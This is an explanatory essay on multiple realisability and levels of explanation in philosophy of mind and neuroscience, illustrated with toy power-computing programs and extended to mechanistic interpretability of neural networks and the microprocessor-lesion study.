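Kim also argued that multiple realisability is a problem for the people who rely on it. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose we examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" isn't a proper law, because observing some pieces of jade doesn't always give us reason to expect the same of others.

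Suppose that one neural state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. If we find that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, Kim thinks we should not expect the same of Martians, since the generalisation is true of humans only because of how human brains are wired.

This leads to a dilemma for Fodor, who says the list of physical realisers is too mixed to be a scientific kind. Pain occurs exactly when something on that list occurs. If the list is too mixed for scientific laws, pain should be too, and there can be no single science of pain, only separate sciences of human pain, reptile pain and so on. But if pain is a scientific kind, Fodor has to explain why the list isn't.

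Kim's jade problem arises for generalisations about the power programs when they concern properties that depend on the realiser. If we found by testing loops that larger exponents take longer, we couldn't assume the same about lookup tables. The problem doesn't arise for the generalisation that doubling x multiplies the output by 16, which holds in B, C and D provided that both inputs are in D's table. This follows from all three computing x⁴, so we don't need to test each program.

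Colin Klein (2008) argued that many multiply realised kinds in science have this problem. Materials scientists call both steel and glass brittle, but few of their discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass. This supports Kim's view, though it leaves open whether psychological kinds are like brittleness. The emergency call seems a better case for Fodor, because the prediction holds for people who learned the number in quite different ways.

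### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

Other critics question whether multiple realisation is as common as Putnam assumed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that philosophers make it look common by comparing minds coarsely and brains in fine detail. These philosophers say a human and an octopus share a mental state, hunger, because both look for food, but count their brain states as different because of small anatomical details. Human and octopus hunger would probably differ too if we compared them in as much detail, and the brain states might count as the same if we compared them more coarsely.

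The power programs can mislead us in the same way. A and B seem to be two realisers of one function if we compare their outputs only for n = 4 but compare their code line by line. A also accepts other exponents, so the programs compute different functions on a finer comparison. And if we compare their methods more coarsely, there is only one realiser, because both multiply by x four times.

Much of what we know about human vision comes from studying monkeys and other animals. Bechtel and Mundale also argued that this research assumes that different species process visual information by the same mechanisms. Kenneth Aizawa replied in 2009 that they misdescribe how researchers map the brain, and that scientists can compare the brains of two species even if their mechanisms differ.

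John Bickle (2003) looked for shared mechanisms at a much lower level. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different nervous systems, but the same chain of molecular signals helps turn their short-term memories into long-term ones. Experimenters have altered a single protein in this chain to produce animals that can form short-term memories but not long-term ones. Bickle expects to find more shared mechanisms like this, because evolution rarely changes molecules that cells depend on.

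Aizawa replied that the proteins in this chain, and the genes for them, differ between species. So the realiser is the same if we describe it as a signalling chain, but not if we describe it as a sequence of amino acids. Bickle's example doesn't settle which description we should use to decide whether two animals have the same realiser.

### Which differences count

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that many differences between realisers are irrelevant. Two corkscrews may differ in colour, or one may be steel and the other aluminium, but they pull out corks in the same way, so Shapiro doesn't count them as different realisations of a corkscrew.

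He then posed a dilemma. If two systems share most of the relevant properties, they aren't different realisations. If they share few, then few laws will apply to both, and the ones that do will be "numbingly dull", such as the fact that all mousetraps can catch mice. We then have little reason to group the two systems together.

Doubling x multiplies the output of any fourth-power program by 16. This generalisation follows from the definition of the kind, so it could be called dull in this sense, but it is useful to someone who wants to replace one such program with another.

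Polger and Shapiro later developed four criteria for multiple realisation. They apply to any two ways of classifying things, such as the classifications used in psychology and neuroscience:

- The two systems belong to the same kind in the higher-level classification.
- They belong to different kinds in the lower-level classification.
- The features that make them different at the lower level are among those that make them the same at the higher level.
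- The lower-level difference is distinct from the ordinary variation within the higher-level kind.

The last two are meant to exclude trivial differences. Two crows' wings may have different numbers of feathers, but that doesn't make them different ways of being a wing.

An experiment on ferrets shows how demanding the criteria are. Researchers redirected the nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that the signals went to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The animals could still see, but considerably worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Many philosophers took this as proof of multiple realisation, but Polger and Shapiro argue that the difference in the brain only explains a difference in vision, so it doesn't show two ways of doing the same thing.

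Here is how the criteria apply to the power programs:

| Pair | Same at the higher level? | Different at the lower level? | Does the difference help produce what they share? | Is it more than ordinary variation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on two identical chips, one in a black case and one in a white case | yes, same algorithm | no, same circuits | no | no |
| B on two types of processor | yes, same algorithm | yes, different circuits | yes | yes |
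| A with n = 4, and B | yes, same function | only if we classify programs by their code | yes, if so | yes, if so |
| B and C | yes, same function | yes, different algorithms | yes | yes, for whole numbers |
| C and D, for x from 0 to 9 | yes, same function | yes, calculation and lookup | yes | yes |

B and C pass because their different series of multiplications are what produce x⁴ in each. The result is less clear for decimals, which computers round. The two programs group their multiplications differently, which makes them different algorithms but can also make their rounded outputs differ, somewhat as the ferrets' vision differs along with their brains.

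The verdict on B and C also depends on classifying programs by function at the higher level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro deny that behaving the same way is enough to show that two systems have the same psychological function. If psychologists classify mental processes by their algorithms, B and C are different kinds even at the higher level, so they fail the first test. B running on two different processors still passes. It is therefore harder to argue for multiple realisation in psychology from different algorithms than from different hardware.

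The criteria don't always give a stable answer. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects were a case of multiple realisation, but accepted them as one in their 2016 book. They argue that multiple realisation is too rare to refute a modest identity theory, and have never claimed that it doesn't exist.

### Aizawa and Gillett's defence

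Carl Gillett objected in 2003 that Shapiro's argument relies on the wrong idea of realisation. Shapiro assumes that the realised property and the properties that realise it belong to the same object. But scientists usually explain a property of a whole by the properties of its parts, such as a neuron's behaviour by the properties of its proteins. On this view, steel and aluminium corkscrews could count as different realisations after all, because different atoms, bonded differently, make them rigid.

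Aizawa and Gillett argued that multiple realisation, understood in this way, occurs at every level from proteins to social groups, and that scientists aren't troubled by it. When researchers find that a kind has several realisers, they either split it into several kinds or keep it as one, depending on the needs of their theory. Either way, psychologists pay attention to what neuroscientists discover, so multiple realisation doesn't mean they can ignore the brain.

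In 2013, Aizawa described cases in which a change in one part offsets a change in another, leaving the result exactly the same. For example, a rectangle with an area of 12 can measure 3 by 4 or 2 by 6. Such cases answer critics who say that different realisers always produce slightly different results.

In an online discussion with Polger and Shapiro, Aizawa gave the example of the reflex that keeps our vision steady by moving our eyes when we move our heads. Our heads grow between infancy and adulthood, so the reflex has to adjust to keep working. Natural selection would favour a mechanism that does this well, but it would not have adapted ferrets to having their brains rewired. Aizawa therefore thought the ferrets were an unrepresentative test.

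Polger and Shapiro replied that nobody has thought such adjustments prevent reduction. They think the whole purpose of multiple realisation is to prevent reduction, so they don't count these adjustments as examples of it. They acknowledged that the dispute may be partly about words. Both sides can agree that biological parts often compensate for one another and still disagree about whether that supports Fodor.

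### One rhythm from many circuits

Rosenberg (2001) argued that natural selection makes multiple realisation ubiquitous. Selection acts on what a structure does for an organism, so different structures with the same useful effect can all survive. Biologists call this *degeneracy*, the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job or produce the same output. Figdor (2010) argued that neuroscientists already use the concept, for instance when brain scans show that the same task activates different areas in different people, or in one person on different attempts.

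Some of the best evidence for degeneracy comes from the neurons that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. A small circuit of them produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which groups of neurons fire in turn, in a regular cycle. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three model neurons. They ran more than 20 million combinations, varying the version of each neuron and the strength of each connection.

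They then compared the simulated rhythms with recordings from real lobsters. About 450,000 of the simulated circuits, or roughly 2%, had rhythms within the range found in the animals. Some of these circuits produced almost identical activity even though their connection strengths and neuron properties were very different. Changing one value could ruin the rhythm unless other values changed to compensate.

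This was a simulation, so it showed that many circuits could produce the rhythm but not that animals use them. But in 2006, David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured three electrical currents in the same identified neuron in different crabs and found that they varied two- to fourfold.

Degeneracy also has limits, since about 98% of the simulated circuits failed to produce a realistic rhythm. All the circuits had the same three types of neuron connected in the same pattern, so they were more like one design with different settings than like a loop and a lookup table. Aizawa could count them as different realisers with compensating differences, while Polger and Shapiro could treat them as variation within one kind.

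Marino Pagan, Carlos Brody and colleagues (2025) studied rats and found differences in the mechanism itself. The rats heard a series of short sounds, each from the left or right and with a high or low pitch. Depending on a cue, they had to judge either which side had more sounds or which pitch was more common, and ignore the other feature.

The researchers showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions, a network can do this in three basic ways, and that any network that does the task uses one of them or a mixture. In two of them, the cue changes the signals that the sounds produce in the decision-making circuit, and in the third it changes how that circuit processes the signals. The researchers then trained many rats, and all of them did the task well, but brain recordings and detailed analysis of their choices showed that the mixture differed from rat to rat.

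This looks like one function computed by different algorithms within a single species, although the rats' behaviour wasn't identical. As the theory predicted, rats with different mechanisms also differed in how much weight they gave to earlier and later sounds. Bechtel and Mundale could therefore say that the rats were the same only on a coarse measure, the proportion of correct choices. On either view, the differences matter for explaining how rats do the task, because an average over all the animals could have described a mechanism that none of them used.

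## Which level of description explains what a system does

We can describe a running program that computes powers as a function, an algorithm, a piece of code or a pattern of currents in a chip. All four can be true of the same run, so we need a reason other than truth to prefer one when explaining why the program did what it did.

### Four questions about the power programs

| Question | Contrast | What makes the difference |
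|---|---|---|
| Why did the program return 81? | rather than 16 | x was 3 and not 2, and the program computes fourth powers |
| Why does A take longer when n is larger? | rather than the same time | it does one multiplication for each unit of the exponent |
| Why does B give 81 to someone who wants 3⁵? | rather than 243 | its code contains exactly four multiplications |
| Why does changing one multiplication in A to an addition give 13? | rather than 54, as in B | all four steps use the same line of code |

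The first answer needs only the function. A (with n = 4), B, C and D all return 81 for input 3 and 16 for input 2, so this contrast is the same whichever of them ran.

We can't answer the second question by citing the function, because a table of powers could cover the same inputs and take about the same time for every exponent. Citing the loop is slightly too specific, because separate unrolled programs for each exponent would also take longer as the exponent grew.

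"It only computes fourth powers" is a fair answer to the third question, and it also covers C and D. But someone who wants to repair B needs to know about the copied lines. Adding a fifth copy to B gives 243, while adding another squaring step to C gives 3⁸, or 6,561. Only the fourth question requires knowing that A has a loop and B has copies.

Philosophers call these questions *contrastive*, because they ask why one thing happened rather than another. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. To explain why Socrates died rather than lived, we need to mention little more than the poison in his drink. If we want to explain the event of his death without contrasting it with anything, everything that made any difference to it is relevant.

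Psychologists ask contrastive questions too. In a 1969 study by Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. They took as long to answer "yes" as to answer "no". Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before they answer, since stopping at a match would have made the "yes" answers faster on average. His explanation of the response times describes the steps people go through, without mentioning any part of the brain.

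### Keeping only what makes a difference

In 1975, Hilary Putnam gave an example of an explanation that improves when we leave out microscopic detail. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the board and peg are rigid and the peg's shape fits only the square hole. In principle, someone could calculate the same result from the position of every particle in the peg. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would hide the few facts that matter. It also wouldn't show that a peg made of some other rigid material would behave the same way.

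James Woodward adapted a similar requirement, called *proportionality*, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "Because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", which is too narrow since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, or "because it was coloured", which is too broad since it wouldn't have pecked at blue. For Woodward, a good description of a cause shows when the effect would have been different and includes as little else as possible.

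Proportionality often favours more abstract descriptions, but not always. If we want to know why A returned 81 rather than 16, the loop is as irrelevant as the exact shade of red. But to explain why one edit gave 13 rather than 54, we have to describe the code, because "it computes powers" is too broad.

The proportionality requirement also depends on which alternatives we consider. Program B does four multiplications. If we ask why it does four rather than five, the answer is the exponent, but if we ask why it does four rather than two, the answer is that B doesn't square its intermediate result as C does. We have to choose the alternative before we can use proportionality to select a level.

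### Mechanism sketches

Psychologists often explain a complex ability by dividing it into simpler ones, a method philosophers call *functional analysis*. "It multiplies by x four times" is a functional analysis of program B, because it lists the operations but not the circuits that perform them. In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that functional analyses are *mechanism sketches*, mechanistic explanations with some of the structure missing. In a blog post about this work, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded that psychology isn't distinct from neuroscience, since both describe the same mechanisms.

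The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a sketch, which has gaps that nobody can fill yet, from a *mechanism schema*, which leaves out details that scientists could supply. Words like "activate" or "inhibitor" often mark the gaps in a sketch. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema, because biologists can fill in the particular sequences and the processes that each arrow stands for. "It multiplies by x four times" is a schema for an engineer who knows the chip, but it would be a sketch if a neuroscientist used it to describe a brain.

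Mechanists also distinguish both of these from a *phenomenal model*, which describes a system's inputs and outputs without its internal causes. In the encyclopedia's example, heating explains why a particular balloon expanded, but the law that gases expand when heated doesn't explain why balloons behave that way. They expand because heated gas molecules move faster and hit the inside of the balloon harder. Similarly, the input 3 explains why a fourth-power program returned 81, but "it computes fourth powers" doesn't explain how the program computes them. Mechanists can therefore accept the first answer in the table and still want to examine the program's internal workings.

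Weiskopf (2020), in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, rejects the claim that functional analyses are sketches. Weiskopf thinks psychologists may divide up the mind in ways that don't match the physical divisions of the brain, much as Fodor argued that laws about money hold across physically different kinds of money. Weiskopf also thinks psychologists' models can give adequate explanations without help from neuroscience.

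Weiskopf compares two kinds of diagram. In a drawing of the junction between two nerve cells, shapes and distances on the page correspond to shapes and distances in the tissue that affect how the junction works. A psychologist's diagram of short-term memory has boxes for components and arrows for the flow of information, but the length of an arrow has no meaning, and the model doesn't specify where in the brain each component is. Similarly, economists explain how a central bank influences other banks by setting the rate at which they borrow, without needing to ask where the money market is located.

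Piccinini and Craver had allowed for cases like this, saying that a part might be so spread out that it would "defy tidy structural description". Weiskopf replies that if anything can count as a part, every complex system is a mechanism, and calling psychological explanations mechanistic no longer means much.

Weiskopf also points out two ways to make a model more complete. We could fill gaps in the algorithm, for example by adding to our description of program A that r starts at 1 and that the loop stops after n passes. Or we could go down a level to the hardware and describe how the chip multiplies. Filling gaps in the algorithm is enough to explain why A takes longer as n grows, which happens however the chip multiplies, but not why a single multiplication takes as long as it does.

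Barberis's *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs* divides Piccinini and Craver's position into three claims: functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind, that kind is mechanistic, and functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. The third claim is the hardest to defend for every question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, mechanists hold that an explanation of how something works must include some detail about its internal causes, but not that more detail is always better. A full description of A's algorithm arguably already includes such detail.

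Rumana argues that Piccinini and Craver are right about explanations of a single event that don't contrast it with an alternative, because the physical parts made a difference to that event. But Rumana holds that a functional analysis can be enough for a contrastive question, or for a general explanation that covers physically different systems.

Rumana then asks whether the task a system performs is part of its mechanism. If a task is just what a mechanism does, functional analysis adds nothing new, but it does add something if tasks exist independently of mechanisms. The third question about the power programs seems to support independence. B's answer is right for someone who wants 3⁴ and wrong for someone who wants 3⁵, even though the code, the chip and the run are the same.

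### Is the loop counter part of the mechanism?

Even if explanations should mention parts, mechanists need a way to choose them. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that they haven't properly explained what makes something the right part or the right level. Craver's best-known proposal, from 2007, is a test called *mutual manipulability*. Something belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if:

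1. it is physically part of the system;
2. some change to what it does changes the behaviour of the whole;
3. some change to the behaviour of the whole changes what it does.

Something that fails both the second and third conditions doesn't belong. Officially, the test leaves open whether something that fails only one of them belongs.

In program A, Python keeps the real count in a hidden object and copies it into the variable i at the start of each pass. The variable goes from 0 to 3 when n is 4, and from 0 to 4 when n is 5, so it looks like a counter and meets the third condition. But nothing in the program uses i, so overwriting it during a run doesn't change the output.

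*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes a similar case from Craver's book. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, but preventing the increase wouldn't stop them. Craver concluded that the increase isn't part of the mechanism, despite the official rule about failing one condition. By the same reasoning, i isn't part of the mechanism either.

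The hidden count, by contrast, meets both conditions. Suppose it starts at 0, goes up by 1 after each pass and ends the loop when it reaches n. If we run A on 3 and 4 and add an extra 1 to the count after the first pass, the loop runs only three times and returns 27.

Critics found a problem with the third condition. The behaviour of a whole consists of what its parts do, so we can't change the whole first and then check whether the parts change. A run of A on 3 and 5 doesn't cause its own fifth pass, because the fifth pass is part of the run.

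Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, agree that wholes and their parts can't cause one another. They treat a behaviour as a process that leads from an input to an output, and ask whether the part lies causally between the two. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To find out whether a certain neuron belongs to the mechanism, researchers can do three experiments:

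- Touch the head while blocking the neuron, and see whether this prevents or alters the worm's retreat.
- Stimulate the neuron directly, and see whether the worm backs away.
- Touch the head normally, and see whether the neuron fires as the worm backs away.

The neuron's activity must also be of the same kind and in an overlapping range in all three. Strong enough stimulation would kill the neuron, but a light touch to the head never does, so the neuron's death doesn't show how the worm normally responds to touch.

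The hidden count passes this version too. If we hold it at 0, the loop never ends and the program never returns an answer. If we run A on 3 and 3 and set the count back by 1 after the first pass, we get 81 instead of 27. The count goes up with every pass in a normal run, but all the values we gave it also occur in normal runs. Setting it to −1,000 would produce a thousand extra multiplications, but that result wouldn't match a normal run, where the count is never negative.

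Baumgartner and Casini object that the new test finds only ordinary causes, although Craver originally wanted a non-causal relation between wholes and parts. In their view, touching the worm's head doesn't change the behaviour we want to explain, which is the link between touch and movement. To change that link, we would have to rewire the worm. Similarly, giving A a new input doesn't change the function A computes, but editing its multiplication does.

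Their other objection is that the revised test can show that something belongs to a mechanism but never that it doesn't. Craver and colleagues accept that some genuine parts fail it. Either kidney alone can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one has no effect on it, even though both belong to the mechanism. A program could likewise run C and D together and return whichever answer came first, so disabling one would leave the output unchanged. Accepting that genuine parts can fail the test allows for such backups, but it means that failure is no longer grounds for excluding the idle variable i.

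### One computation, many mechanisms

These tests identify the parts of a particular system, but many different systems can perform the same computation. This is a problem for philosophers such as Piccinini, who hold that a computer is a special kind of mechanism. According to Haimovici's *A problem for the mechanistic account of computation* (2013), their account treats computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation.

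The problem is a dilemma. If we identify a computation only by what the parts do, physically different systems can share it, but we leave out the structure that a good mechanistic explanation is supposed to include. If we also identify it by structure, Haimovici concludes that computations can't be multiply realisable. Program B running on a phone would then perform a different computation from program B on a desktop computer.

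Piccinini can't easily accept the second option, because he holds that computation is *medium-independent*. According to *Miscomputing Individualistically*, this means we must be able to explain a computing system's behaviour without referring to the medium it works in. Medium independence is stronger than multiple realisability. Removing a cork from a bottle is multiply realisable because there are several ways to do it, but it isn't medium-independent because they all have to act on a cork. Multiplication is medium-independent because it can work on voltages, water levels or wooden rods.

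One reply is that a description can be abstract and still be mechanistic. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that biologists often explain a system by how its parts are connected, and leave out most of what they know about the parts themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how such patterns of connection recur, and behave similarly, in very different mechanisms. We can describe program A this way. One part stores the running product, another multiplies it by x, a third counts the passes, and a fourth compares the count with n. This description names the parts and their organisation, but it could fit both a silicon chip and a machine made of water troughs.

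Piccinini answered Haimovici similarly in 2015, arguing that computational explanations are very abstract but still put weak constraints on physical structure. For example, whatever stores r must have enough distinguishable states to hold every value that r can take. But the weaker these constraints are, the less his position differs from Weiskopf's view that functional explanations needn't specify physical structure.

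The reply works if "one computation" means one algorithm, because a single schema then covers many machines and engineers can fill it in differently for each. If the phrase means one function, the reply fails, because B, C and D share no such schema. D, for example, has nothing that multiplies. Mechanists can accept this too, since a mechanism explains how a system produces some behaviour, and the definition doesn't require every system to produce it in the same way. Multiple realisability is a problem only for someone who wants to infer a shared mechanism from a shared function.

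### Explaining a trained network

The same dispute has now reached research on neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which has to meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself, and not the surrounding software that selects words or runs other tools.
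- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist, and not just to convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows the steps from input to output without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show that it is wrong.

A rule that predicts a network's answers is therefore not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which also requires its intermediate values to match the network's activations layer by layer. Suppose someone explains program B by saying that it squares x twice. For x = 3, this gives the right output but the wrong steps, because it predicts 9 and 81 when B produces 3, 9, 27 and 81. But like the interchange interventions, explanatory faithfulness can't distinguish A from B, so it wouldn't help with the question about the single edit.

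Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who has to guarantee that a network is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Researchers' methods also rest on assumptions. A *sparse autoencoder*, for instance, rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features, so anyone who uses it assumes that the network's features combine that way.

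Our goals determine which of a network's steps we describe, but the steps themselves don't depend on anyone's goals, so our explanations can still refer to real things. A bigger uncertainty is whether people can understand those steps at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand at least the algorithms networks use to handle new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

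*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats computational explanation as a type of causal explanation in which an algorithm specifies the relevant causes. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm's variables have effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the network.

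The main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and animals. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. One simple algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a neural network to solve the puzzle and looked for the two intermediate results inside it. They couldn't match either result to a particular set of units. But when they looked at combinations of units, by rotating the space of activations, they found variables that behaved as the algorithm required. An intermediate result can therefore be spread across units and still be something researchers can change with predictable effects. This supports Piccinini and Craver's claim that parts can be spread out, and Weiskopf's point that the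 steps of an algorithm needn't match a system's obvious physical divisions.

A rotation is a modest change of description. A recent theorem shows that if we allow any change at all, then under fairly mild conditions every network implements every algorithm that gives the same outputs and is small enough to fit inside it. This resembles the argument that a rock runs every program, except that the match between the system's states and the program's must also hold under interventions.

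Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept this permissive definition of implementation, but they deny that every implementation gives us a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behaviour we have already observed. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child compares the pairs as the algorithm does, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too. If the child fails, the original explanation was too general.

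The same check works on the power programs. Someone who has seen D run only on inputs from 0 to 9 might explain it as squaring x twice, and could even invent a complicated matching between those steps and D's internal states. That explanation predicts that D will return 10,000 when x is 10, but D stops with an error because its table has no entry for 10.

Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms found inside language models can help with this kind of prediction. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, so a model that uses a general method should do equally well with Canadian dollars and Turkish lira. Jing Huang and others found that locating an algorithm's variables inside models helped predict how the models would do on task variants where other prediction methods could fail.

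An explanation can predict well without fitting perfectly. A network might solve the puzzle with pairs of objects for every input except one. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network exactly. But Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, and we need something like it to call the one odd answer a mistake.

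## The case against working upward from parts to function

The researchers who found an algorithm for the same-or-different puzzle inside a neural network already knew which algorithm they were looking for. Someone who starts from the parts alone has no such guide, and the variety of possible implementations can make the task look hopeless:

1. One function can have many implementations.
2. Someone who takes a system apart sees only one of them.
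3. The parts don't show what they are for.
4. Therefore, nobody can work out a system's function from its parts.

The first two premises are true, but they don't support the conclusion. The third is often true and accounts for much of the difficulty. The argument leaves out another obstacle, which is the amount of work the search takes.

### What the variety of implementations rules out

Many people share a birthday, so a date doesn't tell us whose birthday it is. But once we know who the person is, only one date can be right. Programs and functions are related in the same way. Let F(p) be the function that program p computes when x is a whole number from 0 to 9. For the unrolled program, the squaring program and the lookup table,

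F(B) = F(C) = F(D).

We therefore can't work out the program from the function. But each program has only one F, and we can find B's by following r through the four multiplications, which give x, x², x³ and x⁴. The existence of C and D doesn't affect this calculation.

Premise 1 does rule out working downward from function to mechanism. Someone who knows only that a program returns fourth powers can't conclude that it multiplies anything. The premise also rules out inferring one system's mechanism from another's, because finding four multiplications in B is no evidence that D contains any. The rats that judged sounds by different mixtures of mechanisms are a biological example.

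A complete description of a system's parts, their connections and their behaviour determines what the whole system does, but finding the answer can still be hard. By Rice's theorem, no general method can work out what every program does, even from its complete code.

A program's history may also be missing from its parts. Tools can often roll repeated code back into a loop, but the 81 in program E could have come from 3⁴ or 9². E's function is still obvious from its code, which always returns 81.

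One mechanism can also fit several descriptions. Suppose a component produces a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If low stands for 1, its output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Its physical behaviour is the same either way, so to choose between the descriptions we have to look outside the component, at what supplies its inputs and what uses its output.

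### From a broken radio to a microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) gave a comic version of premise 3 by imagining biologists trying to repair a radio with the methods they use on cells. According to a summary in the blog post *can biologist fix radio* (2010), they sort the components by appearance, break some to see which ones stop the sound, and smash radios to see which parts end up near each other. These methods don't work for components that need tuning, presumably because a badly tuned part can look just like a well-tuned one. Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop a better, more quantitative language for describing signals in cells, which doesn't imply that they should stop studying the parts.

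Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned the joke into an experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They chose it because engineers understand it at every level. An earlier team had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were wired. A simulation based on this wiring could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated these games as three "behaviours" of the chip, much as a neuroscientist might study three behaviours of an animal.

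The simulation reproduced what the chip does from its wiring and the games' code, which is good evidence that a low-level description fixes behaviour. But someone could run the simulation without understanding the chip. An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on other units to carry it out, including registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to an explanation like this.

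They first analyzed the wiring with an algorithm designed to find types of neuron. It sorted the transistors in one region into groups, including some that store information and some that reverse a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups fell far short of explaining how it computes.

Neuroscientists also study *lesions*, or damage to particular parts of the brain. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

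| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and no designer assigned any of them to a game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some are "Donkey Kong transistors", and doubt that the conclusion would generalise to other games.

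We can reproduce the mistake with the power programs. Suppose the three behaviours are computing the fourth powers of 0, 1 and 3. If we delete one multiplication from B, it still gives the right answers for 0 and 1 but returns 27 for 3. If we change the 81 in D's table to 0, D is also right for 0 and 1 and wrong for 3. Each program now seems to have a part dedicated to the number 3. D does, but the intact B uses that multiplication for every input. Testing x = 2 shows the difference, because the damaged B returns 8 instead of 16 and the damaged D is still right.

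### Recording the whole chip

Jonas and Kording also recorded the chip's activity without damaging it. Neuroscientists often measure how a neuron's firing rate changes with some feature of the world, such as the brightness of an image. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared the firing rates with the brightness of the last pixel the game had drawn. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but the researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting pixel brightness. They suspected that the apparent tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

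The next analysis covered how 64 of the chip's transistors fired together. Most pairs were weakly correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted the whole group's activity very poorly. Researchers have found the same combination in real neurons and often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. On the chip, a very simple kind of interaction produced it.

The average activity in each region of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. In neuroscience, such rhythms might suggest how regions communicate, but on the chip they were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then used *Granger causality*, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, a register that holds results. But it missed the reverse influence for Pitfall,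 and for Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The analysis had detected important signals, but it didn't explain what the chip did with its instructions.

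### What would have worked better

Jonas and Kording blame the methods for these failures and don't claim the chip is impossible to understand. They say the lesions could have been more informative if they had isolated a single function, perhaps by making the processor do the same arithmetic operation at every step. A game uses many operations at once, so when one fails to start, it is hard to tell which of them the lesion damaged. They also recorded only the start of each game, because the simulator was too slow to run them for long. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

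These results are therefore evidence against one way of working upward, which is to collect data on complicated behaviour and hope that the organisation will emerge. They are weaker evidence against carefully designed experiments on small groups of parts.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes experiments that start with a single transistor. We could vary its voltages and see how it responds, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the basic logic gates. We could identify an adder by setting the state of a slightly larger circuit and observing its output. Repeating this for every module and combining the results with the wiring diagram might give us the engineer's explanation.

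Benster doubts that this would be as easy in a brain, because nobody knows whether brains have a similar hierarchy of modules. When Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed cells in an area that researchers thought was important for swimming in young zebrafish, the fish swam more often. But the team also stimulated small groups of neurons and mapped which others responded, an approach that Jonas and Kording hadn't tried on the chip.

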